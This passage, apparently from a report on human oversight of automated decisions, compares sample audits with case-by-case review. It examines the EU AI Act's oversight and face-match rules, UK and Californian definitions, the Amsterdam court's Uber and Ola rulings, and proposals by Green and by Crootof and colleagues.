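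That much work is impossible for millions of posts or insurance claims. Planted errors and audits suit large caseloads because the work involved depends mainly on how many cases the organisation tests. Judgement-first review can suit both small and large caseloads, since an organisation with a heavy workload could use it only for a random sample and for decisions that could do serious harm.

Ghanem predicts that when volume is high, carefully auditing a sample of decisions will catch more errors than having a person approve each one. This is still a hypothesis, and it depends on what happens after the audit, because the audit alone can correct fewer errors. Suppose reviewers have 100 hours for 10,000 decisions, of which 500 are wrong. If they spend 36 seconds on each and accept 90 percent of the wrong ones (the follow rate), they correct 50 errors. If they instead spend 12 minutes on each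 of 500 random decisions, they will come across about 25 errors and, even with a follow rate of only 10 percent, correct 22 or 23.

Reviewing a sample carefully does better only if reviewers trace the errors to a cause and fix the other decisions that cause affected. Meta could have done this with the police cartoon, since deleting one entry from its image bank would have stopped all the wrongful removals. If the errors have nothing in common, reviewers would do better to check the cases most likely to be wrong or to cause serious harm.

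## What laws on meaningful human oversight can and cannot secure

Organisations that plant errors or audit overrides usually do so by choice. Laws on human oversight mostly regulate other things, such as the reviewer's training, what they can see, and whether they may change the result. The European Union, the United Kingdom and California have adopted detailed rules of this kind since 2024, though many of the duties do not yet apply as of December 2026.

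### What the AI Act asks of reviewers

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, scores people's credit or identifies faces for the police. It divides the duties between the *provider*, which develops the system, and the *deployer*, which uses it.

Article 14 mainly requires the provider to design the system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. According to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), these people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output in any particular situation, and stop the system. The design must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. All of this applies only "as appropriate and proportionate".

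Article 14 of the EU AI Act is unusual among laws in naming automation bias, but awareness of the bias is a weak remedy. In the Pakistani trial, flawed advice misled even doctors trained to evaluate AI output. A provider could probably satisfy the awareness requirement with a warning in the manual.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Neither Article 26 nor Article 14, which covers human oversight, mentions giving overseers enough time or access to information the system did not have. A regulator could treat both as part of "support", but the Act also preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources.

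Even a well-trained overseer may lack the information to understand the system. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff on hiring software built on another company's language model. The software reads CVs, scores applicants and produces a shortlist from which a recruiter chooses. Punzi and colleagues warn that the model's developer may not disclose enough for the employer to oversee the software meaningfully. Even with better documentation, a recruiter who sees only the shortlist cannot choose a good applicant whom the software left out.

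The Act also contains a small incentive for judgement-first review. A system can avoid the high-risk category if it only looks for unusual patterns in decisions that people have already made, and is not meant to replace or influence those decisions without proper human review. But systems that profile people cannot use this exemption, so it will rarely apply to credit scoring or assessing job applicants.

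### Two people for a face match

Article 14 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, which includes police face searches. Nobody may act on an identification unless at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The Act does not define "separately", which could mean that neither person knows the other's conclusion, as in the FBI's blind verification.

An invented example shows how much a second verifier might add. Suppose a face search produces 100 wrong matches, of which 50 are close lookalikes. Each verifier accepts 90 percent of the lookalikes and 10 percent of the others, so one verifier alone would accept 50 wrong matches. If the second copies the first, all 50 get through. If they work separately, about 41 still get through:

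50 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 41

If the two verifiers' errors were unrelated, only 25 wrong matches would get through. Keeping the verifiers apart stops nine wrong matches, but most of the rest are lookalikes who fool both verifiers. An alibi or phone records would be a better check on those.

The Act lets EU or national law waive the two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider the rule disproportionate. This exemption is not available to private companies, and it covers fields where a wrong match can get someone jailed or deported.

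The system must also log when each use began and ended, which database it searched, which image led to a match, and who verified the result. The log does not have to include each verifier's conclusion, so an auditor might not learn that one of them had doubts. Deployers must keep logs for at least six months, which can be too short for a criminal case. In Christopher Gatlin's case, the judge watched the video of the lineup two and a half years after it took place.

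Article 26 also regulates searches after the event, in which police compare a recorded image with a database. To search for a particular suspect, police need authorisation from a court or a suitable administrative authority, either beforehand or within 48 hours. They don't need authorisation when they are first trying to identify a possible suspect from objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. Police in St. Louis had a video of the attack but no name, so this exception would probably have covered the search that led them to Gatlin.

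The article also forbids police from making a decision with adverse legal effects "based solely on the output" of such a search. A signed identification from a tainted lineup would satisfy this sole-basis rule. A more useful provision requires police to record every search in the case file and show the record to regulators on request. That would make it harder for police to hide the software's role, as Detective Legg did in Cleveland, but the article does not itself entitle the defendant to see the record.

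Article 5 of the Act comes closer to a corroboration rule. It bans AI that predicts whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits, but allows AI to support a human assessment that is "already based on objective and verifiable facts" directly linked to a criminal activity. Because those facts must come first, the software cannot have led investigators to them. A similar requirement for arrests after a face match would mean police needed some evidence against a person before the software identified them. That would rule out most searches for unknown suspects, so a workable rule for face searches would have to allow independent evidence found afterwards.

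### What applies in December 2026

Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply to any high-risk system. They were due to apply to most of the uses described here from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | In force |
| AI Act, ban on adverse decisions based solely on live face recognition by police | In force since February 2025 |
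| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26, for uses such as credit, hiring and policing | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, rules on automated decisions | In force since February 2026 |
| California's rules on automated decision technology | Adopted; companies must comply from 1 January 2027 |

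Many older systems will be exempt from the AI Act's requirements for longer. A high-risk system on the market before the relevant deadline is exempt until its design changes significantly. If a provider has lawfully sold one unit by then, it can keep selling the same model, so an employer could install an old hiring system in 2029 and neither article would apply. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, whatever their age.

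The omnibus also weakened a duty that already applied. Organisations previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had "a sufficient level" of AI literacy. They now only have to support the development of AI literacy, and need not guarantee any particular level for anyone. Article 26 still separately requires trained overseers, but that duty has been postponed.

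EU lawmakers attributed the delay partly to the late arrival of technical standards. A provider that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and have since published one standard, on quality management. The committees writing the others will considerably influence what "effectively" overseeing a system means in practice. They could include in those standards a test of how many errors people catch.

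A separate proposal would amend the GDPR. The European Commission's original version, from November 2025, would let companies treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would make it easier to justify refusals like the one the Austrian energy supplier sent within a minute. Member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that talks with the European Parliament were still to come.

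### The British and Californian definitions

The UK's 2025 Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. Heavy reliance on a score therefore counts against the claim that a person was meaningfully involved, which achieves part of what the European Parliament wanted when it tried to add "or predominantly" to the GDPR.

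However, the Act also relaxed the restriction on automated decisions. Organisations may now make most significant decisions without human involvement if they inform the person, let them respond, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. An organisation whose reviewers count as meaningfully involved does not owe people these particular safeguards, so it has a reason to overstate their involvement. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful, which could close this gap or widen it.

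California's rules define human involvement more precisely. The reviewer must know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The rules cover businesses that use software to make important decisions about lending, housing, education, work or healthcare. If a process doesn't meet this definition, the business must tell people about the technology and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. One exception is for businesses that let people appeal to a qualified person who can overturn the decision.

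The requirement to analyse other relevant information is the best part of this definition. A reviewer who clicked through fifty insurance claims in ten seconds would clearly fail it. But the requirement does not ensure that the other information is independent of the AI. A recruiter might carefully read an AI-written summary of an interview along with the AI's score, and both could contain the same mistake.

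### The Uber and Ola drivers

European regulators have tried to distinguish real human involvement from a mere sign-off. In their 2018 guidelines on Article 22 of the GDPR, they warned that an organisation cannot avoid the article by "fabricating human involvement". Under the guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The Dutch data protection authority's 2025 draft guidance also covered working conditions, such as time pressure.

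In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to ride-hailing drivers from Britain and Portugal. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software flagged signs of fraud. The company said specialist staff had investigated the alerts, and that two employees had to agree before deactivating an account. A lower court had accepted this explanation in 2021.

The appeal court found that Uber had not shown that the staff's role was much more than symbolic. Among other things, the company had not adequately explained their qualifications and knowledge. The deactivations therefore counted as automated decisions, and the drivers were entitled to information about the reasoning behind them. In a parallel case against Ola, the court ordered the company to explain its use of fraud probability scores and earnings profiles, which could affect the work drivers received.

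The Uber ruling makes nominal review riskier, because Uber had to show what its employees contributed, and two signatures were not enough. Uber would have had a much stronger case if it had documented that two well-trained people spent an hour on each alert. But those people could still have repeated the software's mistake if they had looked only at the journey data that triggered the alert. Talking to the driver might have revealed an innocent explanation that the data did not contain.

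### Which failures the tests would catch

The tests differ most in how well they detect nominal review. None of them reliably detects a sincere review that shares the machine's errors.

| Test | Ignored rule | Nominal review | Sincere review that is not independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: no police decision based solely on a face match | Yes, if the file is honest | Sometimes | No |
| AI Act: two separate verifications | Yes, from the log | Only with evidence beyond the log | Partly |
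| European guidelines: authority, competence and relevant data | Yes | Yes, if the organisation must prove what reviewers did | Rarely |
| California: analysis of the output and other information | Yes | Yes, with records of what reviewers read | Only if the other information is independent |
| Amsterdam court: more than a symbolic role | Yes | Yes | No |

Detection also depends on someone bringing a case or inspecting the records. The Uber and Ola drivers knew which company had made the decisions and had a union to support them. A defendant who never learns about a face search cannot ask a court to apply any of these tests.

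British guidance goes a little further by covering results. The Information Commissioner's Office has warned that if reviewers routinely agree with an AI system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. The SCHUFA judgment also depended on how often low scores led to refusals. Both tests consider how often people agree with the machine, but reviewers of an accurate system should agree with it most of the time, so a regulator also needs to know how often they agreed when it was wrong.

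### Why the law examines powers

An organisation can prove a reviewer's powers before the system decides any cases by showing a regulator a job description, a training certificate and a screen with an override button. It is much harder to establish how often the reviewer follows wrong outputs, because somebody has to find out which outputs were wrong. When a loan is refused or a defendant is detained, nobody may ever learn whether the output was right.

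Courts also decide individual cases. Even if a judge hearing one driver's complaint knew that reviewers let 30 percent of a system's errors stand, the judge would not know whether the system had made an error about that driver. The judge could find out whether anyone had opened the driver's file. Under the GDPR, the judge must decide whether the decision was solely automated, and it was not if a person carefully considered the case, even if that person reached the wrong answer.

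A legal limit on the follow rate would be hard to set, because a rate of 40 percent might be acceptable for spam and terrible for arrests. A law could instead require organisations to measure and publish the rate.

The AI Act's division of duties is another obstacle. Before selling a system, the provider must test it against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". But the people who will oversee the system work for the deployer, which has no explicit duty to test how well they catch errors. Regulators could fill this gap by reading "effectively" in Article 14 as a standard for results. Providers would then test typical users on cases that include the system's own errors and report how often they follow those errors in the instructions, where providers already have to state the system's accuracy. Deployers could repeat the test with their own staff.

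### Green's case against oversight rules

Green argues that an ineffective oversight rule can leave people worse off than no rule. Governments want to use algorithms for their expected accuracy and consistency, while the public worries about errors and rigid treatment. Requiring human review seems to resolve this conflict. But if the reviewer cannot catch the errors, the rule creates a false sense of security, reduces scrutiny of the system, and allows sellers and agencies to blame front-line staff when something goes wrong.

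Suppose the staff of a hypothetical agency make 600 mistakes in 10,000 cases. The agency adopts an algorithm that would make 1,000 mistakes in the same number of cases, and does so only because the law requires human review. If reviewers catch 200 of those mistakes and introduce none, 800 remain, which is 200 more than the staff made without the algorithm. An audit that compared the reviewed decisions only with the algorithm's own would still show an improvement.

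There is some evidence, including the Indiana and Wisconsin rulings on risk scores, that oversight makes algorithms easier to accept. It is harder to show that agencies would have rejected their systems without oversight, since they also buy software to save money. Comparing similar agencies with and without an oversight rule would test this better than court opinions can.

Green also overstates the evidence against reviewers when he says that most research suggests people cannot reliably perform any of the oversight functions that policies expect of them. The hotline workers in Allegheny County caught many faulty scores, and the dermatologists who used CORA corrected far more of their own mistakes than they introduced. But his argument holds even if some reviewers succeed, as long as lawmakers assume success without checking.

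He proposes *institutional oversight*, which starts before an agency adopts an algorithm. The agency would have to justify in writing why the algorithm suits the decision, and provide evidence that it improves human decisions and that the planned human oversight works. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, the agency should not use it, even with a human reviewer. The agency would have to publish its justification and wait for the public to review and approve it before using the algorithm.

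For a face search, this would require police to show how many wrong matches their investigators drop before an arrest, perhaps starting with staged cases. A rule that only tells detectives to find corroboration assumes they will do this well.

The AI Act has a weaker version of this idea. Under Article 27, public bodies and some private deployers, including those that use AI to score people's credit, must assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe their human oversight measures and notify a regulator, but need not obtain public approval or provide evidence that the oversight works. This duty, too, has been postponed to December 2027.

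In Green's public vote of confidence, a majority might approve a system whose errors fall mainly on an unpopular minority, so the rights test has to come first and be binding. The pilot evidence used for approval can also go out of date. Radiologists who used software to find blood clots rejected far fewer of its findings by the second year. Evidence from the first year would not have shown whether they were still checking properly, so agencies should have to renew it. The proposal also covers only governments, so banks, insurers and social media companies would need separate rules.

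### Regulating people and software together

Crootof and colleagues agree that lawmakers often add a person carelessly, an approach they call "slap a human in it". They disagree among themselves about how much humans improve algorithmic decisions, and do not argue for or against human involvement in general. They propose regulating the whole system of people and software, including the technology's design, its users' abilities and the organisation in which those users work. They draw on the regulation of railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices, and use the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an example to avoid.

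For police face searches, this approach would mean examining every step that can produce a false confirmation. Rules could set a minimum quality for the probe image, keep the second examiner from seeing the first one's conclusion, specify that a lineup alone is not sufficient support, and require police to mention the search in warrant applications. Each measure would have addressed a problem in a known wrongful arrest. A general duty to provide a competent reviewer would have left most of them to the police department.

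The two proposals complement each other. Green's would stop an agency from adopting a system that people cannot safely oversee, while Crootof and colleagues' would improve the remaining systems and could cover private companies. But detailed regulation needs inspectors who understand both the technology and the work, as well as reports of failures. A railway accident is usually obvious, whereas a bank can wrongly refuse thousands of loans without anybody noticing, so comparisons with railways may make such regulation look easier than it is.

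### Dignity, appeal and responsibility

Involving a human can be worthwhile for dignity and accountability even when it does not improve accuracy. Green cites research in which people saw algorithmic decisions as less fair and trustworthy than human ones, and found it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm.

Some decisions also call for discretion. Suppose a benefits claimant misses a deadline because they were in hospital. Software that cancels the payment may have applied the rule correctly, so an audit would find no error, but an official could excuse the delay. The official's job includes using this discretion as well as catching the software's mistakes, and the follow rate would not measure the use of discretion.

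An appeal gives the claimant someone to explain this to. It can also improve accuracy, if the claimant brings a hospital letter that the software never had. Even an unsuccessful appeal may be worthwhile if the official listens and gives an honest reason. An appeal to an official who cannot change the result offers much less, because it only makes the claimant feel heard.

If a doctor has one second to review an insurance claim before signing it, the doctor can be blamed for the decision while the people who set the workload go unnoticed. It is fairer to hold reviewers responsible for what they could have found with the time and information they had, and managers responsible for those conditions.

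These are good reasons to guarantee a hearing even where software is more accurate than the official, but they do not make the official's agreement with the software independent evidence. A law could therefore require both a hearing for the claimant and a separate error check whose accuracy is measured, and allow different people to do each.
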